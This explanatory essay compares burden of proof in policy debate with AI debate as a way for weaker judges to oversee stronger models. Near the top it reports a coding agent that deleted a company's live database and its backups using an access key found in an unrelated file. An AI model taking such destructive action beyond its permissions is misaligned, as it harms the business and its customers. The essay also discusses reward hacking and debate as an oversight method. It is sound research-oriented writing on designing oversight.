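# Burden of proof in policy debate and in AI debate: who should have to justify a proposed action

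## How a policy debate round and an AI debate work

The burden of proof is a debater's obligation to establish a claim or lose. In policy debate, a competitive format for teams from American schools and universities, the side that proposes a change has this burden. AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue in front of a judge, usually weaker than either, who picks the winner. Anyone who designs an AI debate has to decide what each side must prove and who wins when the judge cannot decide. Policy debaters have used one set of answers for decades, so their format is a natural comparison.

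On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting stored data, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file. The data turned out to belong to the live system, and the deletion also erased the backups. The cloud provider, Railway, required no confirmation before the deletion, though it later restored the data.

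Now suppose the agent had needed permission. It asks to delete the storage and argues that the contents are only test data. A second model argues against the deletion, and someone at the company who cannot check the code has to approve or refuse. The approver needs to know whether the agent must prove that the data is disposable or the second model must prove that it isn't. If the second model points out that nobody has confirmed which system the storage belongs to, and the agent never replies, the approver also needs to know whether silence counts as an admission. If both models still sound plausible at the end, the approver must still decide whether to allow the deletion.

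### A policy debate round

Every policy debate round starts from a resolution, a broad statement of what ought to be done, which debaters know in advance and research through the season. The affirmative team presents a plan, one specific proposal that falls under the resolution, and doesn't have to defend everything else the resolution could cover. Most of the argument is about the plan. For example, if the resolution called for stricter rules on AI agents, a plan might require a person's sign-off before any agent deletes live data. The negative team opposes the plan. It usually defends the status quo, which is what continues without the plan, but it may also offer a rival proposal, called a counterplan.

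Each team has two debaters. The tournament's pairing sheet assigns each team to the affirmative or negative side. *Debate 101* (Smelko and Smelko, 2013) explains to high-school beginners that a team that is affirmative in the first round will be negative in the next.

The National Debate Tournament's *Standing Rules* (2026), which govern a championship for American college teams, give every debater one constructive speech of up to nine minutes and one rebuttal of up to six. Teams build their positions in the constructive speeches and argue over who is winning them in the rebuttals. The table lists the order and times of the speeches in college debate, along with the purpose of each as described in Snider's *A Policy Debate*.

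| Order | Speech | Minutes | What the speaker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First affirmative constructive | 9 | Sets out a problem, why the status quo will not solve it, the plan, and why the plan would work |
| 2 | First negative constructive | 9 | Attacks that case and opens new issues, such as harms the plan would cause |
| 3 | Second affirmative constructive | 9 | Defends the case and answers the negative; last chance for new affirmative issues |
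| 4 | Second negative constructive | 9 | Presses the negative's positions; last chance for new negative issues |
| 5 | First negative rebuttal | 6 | Covers the issues that the other negative speaker left aside |
| 6 | First affirmative rebuttal | 6 | Answers everything the negative has raised |
| 7 | Second negative rebuttal | 6 | Picks the issues the negative can win on and weighs them |
| 8 | Second affirmative rebuttal | 6 | Does the same for the affirmative and ends the round |

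After each constructive speech, an opponent cross-examines the speaker for up to three minutes. The questions can clarify a position or draw out a damaging admission, but the questioner has to turn the answers into an argument in a later speech. Each team has ten minutes of preparation time to use between speeches as it likes, and a full round takes about an hour and a half. High-school rounds follow the same format with shorter speeches, typically eight minutes for constructives and five for rebuttals.

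Neither team may make new arguments in rebuttals, so neither can save its best point for a moment when the other can no longer reply. The affirmative speaks first and last, while the negative gives the fourth and fifth speeches. Smelko and Smelko attribute the affirmative's position in the speaking order to its burden of proof, which they compare to that of a prosecutor or plaintiff at trial.

The judge must then name one team as the winner. In a preliminary round of the college championship, the decision is due two hours and forty-five minutes after the official start, and a coin toss settles the result if the judge misses the deadline. The toss is a penalty for lateness, so a judge who is unsure must still choose a winner in time.

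### The 2018 debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a much sparser game. They were at OpenAI, and their worry was that people train AI systems by judging the systems' behaviour, which stops working once the behaviour is too complicated to judge. Their basic version runs as follows:

1. Two agents receive the same question, or the same proposed action.
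2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent won.
5. The reward is zero-sum. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge works from an instruction in ordinary language, for instance "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

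"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The agents follow one line of dispute through a very large tree of possible arguments, instead of listing every consideration for and against each place. If both play well, the outcome of that line is evidence about the whole tree.

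AI debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They regard this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others.

They also give a mathematical analogy for why an opponent should help a limited judge. The analogy replaces the judge with an algorithm $H$ that can only make quick checks. If a single agent answers question $q$ with supporting material $x$, the judge can settle questions of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, meaning that some $x$ passes the check. These questions make up the complexity class NP. If an opponent can respond with $y$, the condition becomes $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, meaning that some answer survives every possible reply, and this form covers harder questions. Each further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size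 of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This shows what the structure permits, but it is little evidence of what any actual debate will achieve, because real debaters don't play optimally and real judges aren't algorithms.

The one experiment in the paper used images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels they chose to reveal, one per turn. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Given six randomly chosen pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. After a six-pixel debate, the honest side won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit at the start. When the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge guessed any wrong one, the honest side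 won only 74.4% of the time. This is a toy setting, but the 14.5-point difference is a small piece of evidence that obliging the liar to commit to a definite claim helps the honest side.

### Self-play and the weaker judge

Irving and colleagues want to train debaters by self-play, in which one model plays both sides and learns from the results. Programs such as AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go and chess this way. Self-play is especially attractive for debate because the two sides are always about equally strong. If Alice were much more capable than Bob, she might tell lies that he could not refute.

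Google DeepMind has since run this kind of training on a large language model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a single model write solutions to competition-style mathematics problems in the role of Alice and attack them in the role of Bob. A smaller model, which was not trained, judged the debates. The researchers sampled its verdict eight times for each debate. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Every problem had a reference answer, but the researchers used these answers only to measure how well the training had worked.

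The judge is weaker than the debaters because debate is meant for cases where the judge can't check the answer unaided. Experimenters can create this gap by hiding information from the judge. In the setup Julian Michael describes in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the judge sees only the passages they quote. Experimenters can also choose a judge that is worse at the task. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash judged debates between copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro about abstract visual puzzles. Working alone, the debater model solved 62.5% of the puzzles and the judge model 12.5%. The approver in the database case is more like the judge in the puzzle experiment, because the approver can read the code but reading it doesn't help.

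Many policy debate judges, by contrast, appear to be coaches or former debaters. The National Debate Tournament asks judges not to judge any school they coached or debated for in the previous four academic years, a rule that would hardly be needed otherwise. Policy debate's rules have therefore been used mostly with judges who know the format well, which is a reason for some caution in applying them to AI debate.

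### Training a model and checking an output

In the 2018 proposal, debate is a training method, and the judge's verdicts supply the reward. After training, the model can answer without a debate, so the game stops after step 2. For a system that acts in the world, Irving and colleagues would likewise hold one debate per action during training and none afterwards, hoping the model has learned to propose actions it could defend.

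The approver at PocketOS would instead use debate to check one request before it takes effect. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), much of the research on oversight treats it as a source of training signals, but once a model is in use, the overseer is commonly a user deciding whether to accept a single answer. The risks differ too. During training, an isolated wrong verdict is one bad label among a great many, and the serious danger is a consistent error that the model learns to exploit. When a person is checking a deletion, one wrong verdict is enough to lose the database.

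Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent and the judge may be able to ask questions. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline in 2023. Their consultant has a 50% chance of having to argue for the wrong answer. Elasky and colleagues think this can make consultancy look artificially bad, since it forces a model to defend answers it would never have given. They use "open consultancy", in which the model defends its own answer. An agent that explains its request to a person, who then approves or refuses it, is in effect an open consultant.

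### Two answers, or one answer and a critic

In the holiday example, each debater proposes a destination, and the judge compares the two destinations. This is the symmetric form of AI debate. Neither answer is presumed better at the start, and both debaters have the same burden of proof.

In the proposer-critic form, only the proposer offers an answer or action, and a second model, the critic, examines it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses this form, with Alice as proposer and Bob as critic. The formal protocol in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also uses it. A "Proposer" predicts a label and argues for it over several exchanges, while a "Responder" tries to show that the label is false.

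In the database example, the symmetric form might have one model recommend deleting the storage and the other recommend replacing the faulty credential. The approver would pick the better option, and could leave everything alone only if one of the models had suggested it. In the proposer-critic form, the agent proposes deleting the storage, the critic looks for reasons not to, and if the approver refuses, everything stays as it is.

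The proposer-critic form is the closer match to policy debate, with the proposer as the affirmative and the critic as the negative. The match isn't perfect, because a negative team that runs a counterplan also offers an answer of its own. A deeper difference is how much a speaker has to lay out. Elasky, who debated competitively in high school, discusses this in the comments on a 2026 forum post, *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*. He writes that human debaters have to present their entire argument in the constructive speeches, while the theory of AI debate is mostly about exploring argument trees that are often too large for anyone to set out in full.

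The two formats also differ in how sides are chosen. A policy debater argues the side assigned on the pairing sheet, whether or not they believe in it. In the 2018 game, the agents choose their own positions and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues count this as a safety advantage because no agent is rewarded specifically for fooling the judge.

Many experiments assign sides anyway, including the digit experiment. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also assigns each debater one of two opposing statements, and its instructions forbid conceding during the three rounds. Assigning sides guarantees that one debater argues for the wrong answer, which researchers need to test whether the right answer wins. But these experiments can't show how often debaters would defend the wrong answer if they were free to choose.

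Proposer-critic experiments differ on whether the critic must oppose the proposer. In the protocol of Elasky and colleagues, the critic decides whether to agree. Kenton and colleagues tried two instructions for Bob, the critic: to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, or to present the strongest evidence against whatever Alice had written. The agent that asks to delete the storage has already taken a side, so the designer only has to decide whether the critic must oppose every request, as a negative team does, or may say that this deletion is safe.

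## Burden of proof, presumption and burden of rejoinder in policy debate

Debaters use "burden of proof" loosely to mean the affirmative's obligation to prove the resolution, any speaker's obligation to support a claim, or the obligation to answer what the other team has just argued. A team can meet one of these obligations and still lose the round by failing to meet another.

Ehninger and Brockriede, in *The Anatomy of a Dispute*, explain the basic terms with two men at a bus stop. The only patch of shade has room for one person, and Mr. N is standing in it. Mr. A arrives and says that the shade is rightfully his. Mr. N has the presumption, which here means only that he already occupies the disputed ground. Mr. A has the burden of proof because he wants to change who stands where. He must show both that N should not be in the shade and that A should be. If the bus comes and neither man has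 won the argument, N keeps his place.

### Three obligations

The affirmative in a policy round is in Mr. A's position. It must prove the resolution, normally by proving that its plan is a good idea. Ehninger and Brockriede insist that this burden never shifts, however well the affirmative is doing, because the affirmative started the dispute. A draw isn't enough for the affirmative. It has to finish ahead, but Ehninger and Brockriede are vague about how far. In a single sentence, they describe the winner as having a preponderance of proof and having established the claim beyond reasonable dispute, which are very different standards.

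The duty to support a claim falls on both teams. If the negative says that a plan would bankrupt small firms, the negative has to give a reason, and the affirmative doesn't have to disprove a bare assertion. Textbooks often put this as "he who asserts must prove." Jacobs (2020), in *Recovery and Reconstruction of Principles of Academic Debate as Dialectical Model*, points out that nobody could obey this rule literally, because every argument consists of further assertions, which would need their own arguments, without end. Jacobs argues that in practice debaters have to give reasons when they challenge something the judge would otherwise accept. For example, nobody asks for evidence that losing all of a company's customer records is bad.

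The burden of rejoinder is the obligation to answer an argument once the other team has adequately made it. If a team doesn't answer, the judge treats the argument as granted, and debaters say the team "dropped" it. Vancouver Debate's *Burden of Rejoinder* also uses the term more generally, for the negative's responsibility to engage with the affirmative case at all. In the narrower sense, the burden passes back and forth throughout the round. Jacobs calls it the burden of rebuttal. Ehninger and Brockriede use a slightly wider term, the burden of going forward, which also covers the affirmative's need to present a case.

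Their test for who has the burden of going forward is to imagine the bus arriving early and ending the argument. If it arrives just after A has claimed the shade, a reasonable judge has to decide for N, because A has given no reasons yet. If it arrives after A has made a good case and before N has replied, A wins. If N then successfully attacks that case before the bus arrives, N wins again. The burden of going forward falls on whichever side would lose if the argument stopped, so it keeps shifting, but A has the burden of proof the whole time.

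### The prima facie case and the stock issues

A prima facie case is one complete enough to win if nobody answered it. Until the affirmative has presented such a case, the negative has nothing that it must answer. Debaters traditionally check a case for completeness with a list of questions called the stock issues. Take again the plan to require a person's sign-off before any AI agent deletes live data. Under a resolution calling for stricter rules on AI agents, its stock issues would be:

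- **Harm:** Is there a serious problem? The affirmative might show that agents have deleted live databases and that businesses lost records as a result.
- **Inherency:** Will the problem persist without the plan? If cloud providers are about to require sign-off anyway, nobody needs a law.
- **Solvency:** Would the plan fix the problem? The person signing off would have to notice the dangerous deletions and refuse them.
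- **Topicality:** Does the plan fall under the resolution? A plan to subsidise backup storage might save just as much data, but it isn't a rule on AI agents.

The lists vary, and the one Jacobs gives calls harm "significance" and adds cost, meaning disadvantages that outweigh the plan's benefits. The negative usually raises these disadvantages, since the affirmative can't predict which ones the negative will allege.

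On the traditional view, the affirmative must win every stock issue, while the negative needs to win only one. This is reasonable, because even a terrible harm doesn't justify a plan that wouldn't reduce it. But the requirement is more demanding than it looks. If a judge is 80% confident of the affirmative's position on each of the four issues, and the issues are independent, the judge should be only about 41% confident that the affirmative is right on all of them ($0.8^4 \approx 0.41$). A judge who scored the issues one at a time could therefore give the affirmative all four and still think the case as a whole probably fails.

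Practice is looser than the traditional view. According to Jacobs, nobody now expects affirmative teams to cover every stock issue in their opening speeches, and teams often leave one out. They may think the answer is obvious or hope the negative won't notice the gap.

Jacobs also thinks that textbooks have confused the prima facie case with the burden of proof. Every argument by either team, including a disadvantage alleged by the negative, must be plausible on its face before the other team has to answer it. The burden of proof arises only where there is a presumption to overcome. The first affirmative speech must both be plausible and overcome the presumption against the resolution, and Jacobs suggests that the confusion began because the two requirements coincide there.

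### Whately on presumption

Debate textbooks take the idea of presumption from Richard Whately, an Anglican churchman who published *Elements of Rhetoric* in 1828. For Whately, a presumption in favour of a belief means "such a pre-occupation of the ground" that the belief stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it. He denied that a presumption makes the belief probable. His main example is the prisoner on trial. Presuming a prisoner innocent only means that the accusers must make their case. The court doesn't take innocence for granted, or it would release the prisoner at once, and it doesn't assume that most prisoners are innocent. Similarly, people in possession of property don't have to prove that they own it until someone else shows a claim to it.

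Whately compared the side with the presumption to troops in a fortress, who may be strong enough to hold the walls but not to win a battle in the open. Similarly, people who face a baseless accusation should deny it and demand proof. If they try to prove their innocence instead, they may find only weak evidence and make themselves look guilty. A negative team makes this mistake when it tries to prove that the status quo is excellent, because it only has to defeat the case for the plan.

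Whately argued that existing institutions have a presumption in their favour because change "is not a good in itself", so anyone who demands a change should show cause for it. He was willing to suppose that most institutions could be improved, but he thought the challenger should show that a change for the better is possible, not just that the present arrangement is inconvenient. This is close to the later requirement that the affirmative prove both harm and solvency.

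Presumption can sometimes favour change. Whately held that every restriction is an evil in itself, so someone who wants to abolish one can answer the presumption against change with a presumption against restrictions. The restriction's defenders must then prove that it is necessary. The sign-off plan would face both presumptions because it is a change and a new restriction. If sign-off were already law and the affirmative wanted to repeal it, the two presumptions would conflict. Whately let the presumption against restrictions prevail in his own example, but he gave no general rule for ranking presumptions.

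Whately also thought that the presumption can differ from person to person. In a dispute between an Anglican and a Presbyterian, each may start with a presumption in favour of their own church. This is plausible advice for the two believers, but it gives a neutral judge no basis for deciding who has the burden of proof. Many of Whately's other examples favour his own church. For instance, he argued that critics of bishops and infant baptism had the burden of proof because both had existed for so long.

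Sproule's *The Psychological Burden of Proof* (1974) argued that twentieth-century debate textbooks no longer used presumption as Whately had described it. Ehninger and Brockriede stay fairly close to Whately and keep the idea of occupied ground, but they distinguish natural presumption, which belongs to whatever people think already exists, from artificial presumption, which people assign by agreement, such as the presumption of innocence. They also insist that presumption only describes who occupies the ground, not whether they should.

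Their account doesn't explain why an undecided judge should leave Mr. N in the shade. The judge needs a reason beyond Mr. N's current position, and debate theorists disagree about what that reason is.

### Why the negative should win a draw

In a hypothetical debate about a dam with a crack that grows longer every month, the affirmative wants to drain the reservoir and rebuild the wall, and the negative wants to leave the dam alone. Everyone agrees that the crack is growing, but by the end of the round the judge can't tell whether rebuilding would be better than doing nothing. Under the usual rule, the negative wins. This case is a useful test of the reasons for that rule.

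Rutledge (2000), in *Government's Defense of the Status Quo*, argues that if something exists, it has shown that it can work to some extent. The dam has held until now, which is some evidence that it will hold next year, but that evidence gets weaker as the crack gets longer. The status quo in this debate is also whatever will happen without the plan, including more cracking, rather than the dam as it was last year. Whately's reason for deference is more modest and so holds up better, because a worsening status quo doesn't show that any particular change is good. But it only requires the affirmative to give a reason for the change, which the affirmative has done, and the judge still can't decide.

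One reason for a presumption against change is that large changes can go wrong in ways nobody in the round has thought of. Rutledge's example is an invasion that provokes neighbouring countries and uses up money for vaccinations at home. Rutledge would let the judge allow for such risks even if the negative hasn't named the specific danger. This makes sense when the status quo is stable, but at the dam, doing nothing may well be more dangerous. Rutledge reports that Goodnight, a theorist of argument, questioned in 1980 the assumption that the conservative option is the least risky. If risk is the reason for the presumption, the presumption should go to the safer option, which in this round could be the affirmative's. The severity of each kind of mistaken verdict also matters, and it too may favour either side.

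**Whoever asserts must prove.** Under this principle, the affirmative must justify its claim that the town should rebuild the dam. But the negative must also justify any claim it makes, such as that the wall will last another ten years, so the principle favours the negative only while it sticks to raising doubts. The burden also depends on how the resolution is worded. Rutledge describes a 1985 college resolution that the United States "is justified in providing military support to non-democratic governments." Affirmative teams generally defended existing American policy and claimed the presumption for themselves. This principle gave them the burden of proof because they were asserting the resolution, while the principle of deference put it on the negative because the affirmative was defending what already existed.

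A tournament round needs a winner, so debate needs a rule for ties. Rutledge compares presumption to the baseball rule that a runner who reaches the base at the same moment as the ball is safe. The rule could just as easily have favoured the fielders. A tie rule works as well for the dam as for any other topic, but a verdict that rests on it doesn't show whether the town should rebuild.

The need for a tie rule also doesn't explain why ties should go to the negative. The usual explanation is that this offsets the affirmative's advantages of speaking first and last and choosing the plan. Rutledge looked for statistics showing that speaking order affects who wins and found none. In parliamentary debate, where teams get a new resolution each round and only fifteen minutes to prepare, the side proposing the resolution had been losing about 60% of rounds at most major tournaments. If presumption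 is meant to even out the chances of winning, it should go to the proposing side in that format.

Of the four reasons, the risk of change seems the best one for someone who wants good decisions, and it doesn't always favour the negative. The tie rule explains why there has to be a presumption, but not which side should have it. Policy debaters can usually ignore the conflict between these reasons because the debate community words almost all its resolutions to demand a significant change, as Rutledge notes. The affirmative is therefore asserting the resolution and attacking the status quo at the same time.

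### Judges who test a hypothesis and judges who compare policies

Judges also disagree about what they are deciding. *Forensics as Scholarship* (Goodnight and Mitchell, 2008) describes how tournament debate first produced the stock-issues model and then several rivals between the 1960s and the 1980s. Debaters call these models paradigms. A policy-making judge compares the costs and benefits of the options, roughly as a legislator might. A hypothesis-testing judge asks whether the resolution is true. David Zarefsky, a communication scholar who coached debate at Northwestern University, developed the hypothesis-testing paradigm by analogy with science. The judge begins by doubting the resolution and accepts it only if it survives the negative's attempts to refute it. If the evidence is mixed, the resolution remains unproved and the affirmative loses.

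A policy-making judge and a hypothesis-testing judge could decide the same debate differently. Suppose the affirmative proves that a sign-off law would prevent many deletions at little cost. The negative replies that insurers could prevent them too, by refusing to cover companies without a sign-off procedure. No insurer does this or plans to, and the negative doesn't offer it as a counterplan. A policy-making judge would probably vote affirmative, because the law is better than a status quo in which insurers do nothing. A hypothesis-testing judge might vote negative, because the resolution calls for stricter rules, and if insurers could get the same benefit, the affirmative hasn't shown that rules are necessary.

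Under hypothesis-testing, the negative could then suggest other alternatives, even contradictory ones, because it wasn't recommending any of them. According to Goodnight and Mitchell, debaters came to identify the paradigm with contradictory arguments and other competitive practices, and debate theory moved on. Goodnight and Mitchell regret this and think Zarefsky's idea could have been useful well beyond judging tournament rounds.

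The analogy with science is weakest when somebody has to act. The people responsible for the cracked dam can't suspend judgment for years, as a scientist testing an unproved hypothesis can, because leaving the wall alone is also a choice with consequences. The policy-making judge's question is better suited to a decision like theirs.

Some judges adopt no paradigm. They call themselves *tabula rasa* (blank slate) judges and let the debaters argue about which standard to apply, so the teams can argue about who has the presumption just as they argue about the plan.

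### Counterplans

A negative team that offers a counterplan proposes an alternative to the plan instead of simply defending the status quo. Edwards's *Counterplans in Policy Debate* gives an example in which the affirmative plan promotes patents for green technology and the negative proposes a carbon tax instead. The affirmative may reply with a permutation, which combines the two. For example, it could suggest spending the carbon tax revenue on prizes for green patents. If the combination would be better than the tax alone, the tax is not a reason to reject the plan.

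Rutledge reports Brydon's 1986 view that presumption may go to the affirmative if its plan is the smaller change. The affirmative's patent programme would probably change less than a carbon tax, so on this view the affirmative would win if the two proposals exclude each other and the judge can't tell which is better.

Judges will accept or reject this depending on why they think presumption exists. Those who worry about the risk of change have a good reason to agree with Brydon. Those who see presumption as a fixed rule for ties can still give it to the negative. Hypothesis-testing judges will also favour the negative, since the resolution is still unproved. These judges could therefore pick different winners even if they agreed about every argument in the round.

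Brydon's view seems right for a judge choosing between two policies, but the size of a change is a crude measure of its risk. For example, switching off one safety valve is a small change to a factory, but it can be dangerous. Whatever the judge decides about presumption, the negative has to support what it says about the carbon tax, because both teams have to support their claims.

### Why Lincoln-Douglas debate leaves the burdens open

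Lincoln-Douglas debate is a one-on-one format that the National Forensic League, an organisation for American high-school debaters, introduced in 1979. Its resolutions are mostly about values, such as the claim that the public's right to know matters more than political candidates' privacy. There is no plan to adopt and often no clear status quo, so most of the reasons for favouring the negative don't apply. In the 1990s the League instructed judges on its ballots that the format had no prescribed burden of proof and no presumption.

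Debaters could still argue for a presumption during the round. One resolution concerned whether the First Amendment ought to protect journalists' right to shield confidential sources. Affirmatives often argued that the presumption should lie with a free press, so the state would have to justify forcing journalists to name a source. Negatives often argued that it should lie with the text of the Constitution, which doesn't mention confidential sources.

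Another argument for leaving the burdens open is fairness. A policy affirmative chooses its plan and can spend months preparing it, and the burden of proof partly offsets that advantage. A Lincoln-Douglas affirmative has much less choice in what it defends, so it has a smaller advantage to offset.

However, leaving the burdens open causes problems. Some debaters took it as permission to state a position and demand that the opponent disprove it. A round must also still have a winner, so if it is close and neither debater has argued for a presumption, the judge has to break the tie and may fall back on personal opinion.

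### One round, two verdicts

The sign-off plan can illustrate which burden decides a round. Both versions below are invented and include only the arguments that matter.

In the first version, the opening affirmative speaker shows that agents have deleted live databases and that no rule requires them to ask first. To explain the deletions, the speaker cites a survey in which most staff could not tell a live database from a test copy. The plan would have these same staff approve every deletion, but the speaker gives no reason to think they would refuse the dangerous ones. The negative spends all its speeches arguing that AI agents save companies money, which the affirmative never denied, and neither side mentions solvency again.

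The judge can grant the harm, the inherency and the topicality of the plan. But the affirmative has offered no argument for solvency, and its own survey is a reason to doubt that the plan would work. The negative wins without having answered the case, because the affirmative has not met its burden of proof. Ehninger and Brockriede illustrate this with a bus that arrives before Mr. A has finished making his case. The burden of rejoinder doesn't help the affirmative, since it made no argument on solvency for the negative to answer.

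Some judges might hesitate over this verdict because, on Jacobs's account, debaters must hold each other to their obligations, and a judge presumes that a team has met them unless its opponents object. A judge who applied this strictly could vote affirmative because the negative never pointed out the gap. That would be strange here, since the judge would have to credit the affirmative with an argument that it didn't make and that its own evidence undermines.

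In the second version, the plan requires sign-off from a reviewer who can inspect the live system. The first affirmative speaker cites a trial in which such reviewers stopped nine out of ten mistaken deletions. The first negative speaker argues that reviews would delay urgent repairs. The second affirmative speaker replies that reviews in the trial took less than a minute. The negative doesn't mention delay again and never questions the trial.

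This time the affirmative wins. The judge may suspect that the trial was too small to prove much, but treats the result as granted because the negative didn't raise that objection. The negative also dropped the reply about delay. The affirmative still had the burden of proof, and its case was good enough to meet that burden if unanswered. The negative lost because it didn't meet its burden of rejoinder.

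A better negative team could have used its second constructive speech to present evidence that reviewers outside the trial approve almost every request without reading it. The affirmative would then have had to answer in its next speech or lose on solvency. If it had answered with equally good evidence that reviewers do read the requests, the judge might not have been able to tell which to believe. The negative would then have won on presumption, although neither team had dropped an argument.

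## Who should lose when the judge cannot decide

In the last version of the sign-off debate, the negative won only because the affirmative had the burden of proof. Legal theorists split that burden into parts, and the designer of an AI debate can assign each part separately.

The burden of production is the obligation to present enough evidence to establish a point if nobody replies. The burden of persuasion determines who loses the point if it is still undecided after both sides have finished. The standard of proof is how strong a case has to be to win. Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, use a murder trial to show that the burdens of production and persuasion can fall on different parties. A defendant who claims self-defence must produce some evidence of it. The prosecution must then persuade the court that the killing was not self-defence, and if the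 court remains in doubt, it acquits.

The approver in the database case could divide the work similarly. The critic would have to produce specific evidence that the storage is live, such as a log entry showing customer traffic, before the agent had to respond. The agent would then have to persuade the approver that the storage is disposable. Without the first requirement, the critic could answer every request with "it might be live" and leave the agent to rule out one possibility after another.

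The standard of proof doesn't settle who must produce the evidence. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, imagine a lawsuit in which both parties have a videotape that shows whether the defendant was negligent. Both know what is on it and expect the court to rule for the plaintiff if nobody plays it. A careful defendant would therefore play the tape, so if nobody does, the court can conclude that the defendant was negligent. This inference holds whether the court needs to be 1% or 99% sure of negligence. Likewise, requiring an approver to be very sure before allowing a deletion doesn't settle which model should supply the evidence.

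### How a burden turns an open question into a verdict

Calegari and Sartor also give a formal model of the burden of persuasion, which represents a dispute as a set of arguments that attack one another. Each argument may rest on earlier ones. A small version of the database dispute has four arguments. The agent argues that the storage holds only test data, because it is labeled that way (A1), and therefore that deleting it is safe (A2). The critic argues that the storage belongs to the live system, because a log records customer traffic (C1), and therefore that deleting it is unsafe (C2). Suppose the approver has no reason to trust either the label or the log more than the other.

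The model evaluates the arguments in two stages. The first stage ignores burdens of proof. It accepts an argument only if it has rejected every attacker, rejects an argument if it has accepted at least one attacker, and leaves the rest undecided. A1 and C1 attack each other with equal strength, so both remain undecided, which leaves A2 and C2 undecided too.

The second stage applies the burden of persuasion to whatever is still undecided. If the agent has the burden on "the deletion is safe", the model rejects A2, because an undefeated counterargument remains and one of A2's own steps is in doubt, and then accepts C2. If the critic has the burden on "the deletion is unsafe", the model rejects C2 and accepts A2.

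| Argument | Nobody has the burden | Agent has the burden | Critic has the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: the storage holds only test data | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| A2: so the deletion is safe | Undecided | Rejected | Accepted |
| C1: the storage belongs to the live system | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| C2: so the deletion is unsafe | Undecided | Accepted | Rejected |

The arguments are the same in every column, but the approver refuses the deletion in one case and allows it in another. The burden of proof changes the outcome only because the dispute was unresolved. If the approver had good reason to trust the log over the label, C1 and C2 would be accepted in the first stage, and the agent would lose whichever side had the burden.

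A1 and C1 stay undecided even after the verdict. Calegari and Sartor describe a further step that makes the premises match the verdict, so an approver who refused the deletion would have to accept that the storage is live. It is better to skip that step for the database. The approver refused because the agent hadn't proved its case, so an engineer who later reads the record shouldn't find "live storage" listed as an established fact.

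Burdens can also differ from step to step. In Calegari and Sartor's malpractice example, a patient must prove that the doctor is liable, but the doctor must prove that they were careful. The evidence leaves it unclear whether the doctor followed the medical guidelines. The model applies the doctor's burden first, so the doctor counts as negligent and the patient wins. A designer could similarly make the agent prove that a deletion is safe overall and make the critic prove any claim that another service depends on the storage. Doubt about such a dependency would then count in favour of deleting.

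In Calegari and Sartor's model, a side with the burden of persuasion fails if any step of its argument remains in doubt, as when a prosecutor relies on a witness who may or may not be reliable. This makes long arguments hard to win, because a case with forty steps will nearly always have a doubtful one. Irving and colleagues suggest that, where an argument combines many pieces of weak evidence, debaters could state their confidence in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. That requires degrees of confidence, which Calegari and Sartor's model doesn't have. Calegari and Sartor leave different standards of proof to a future extension.

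### The approval threshold

One way to set the standard is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $p$ be the judge's probability, after the debate, that the proposal is sound. Let $C_{FA}$ be the cost of a false approval and $C_{FR}$ the cost of a false rejection, each compared with making the right decision. Approving has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$, and rejecting has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FR}$. The judge should approve when

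$$(1-p)\,C_{FA} \le p\,C_{FR}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p \ge \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_{FR}}.$$

Suppose wrongly deleting the storage would be nine times as bad as wrongly leaving it alone. With losses of 9 and 1, the approval threshold is $9/(9+1) = 0.9$. A judge who is exactly 90% sure that deletion is right faces an expected loss of 0.9 either way, so it makes no difference which side wins.

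The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harms from the two mistakes. If both mistakes became a hundred times worse, it would still be 0.9. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, makes this point about criminal trials, where lawyers often justify a strict standard by the high stakes. High stakes make a mistaken acquittal worse too, so they don't by themselves favour the defendant. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which corresponds to the "preponderance of the evidence" standard in American civil courts.

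Kaplow thinks the 50% standard would be right only by coincidence for decisions about future conduct, such as granting a licence or approving a drug. A drug that helps fewer than half of patients may deserve approval if it helps those patients dramatically and its side effects are mild. A driving examiner should be surer of a driver who will carry hazardous substances than of one who wants an ordinary licence.

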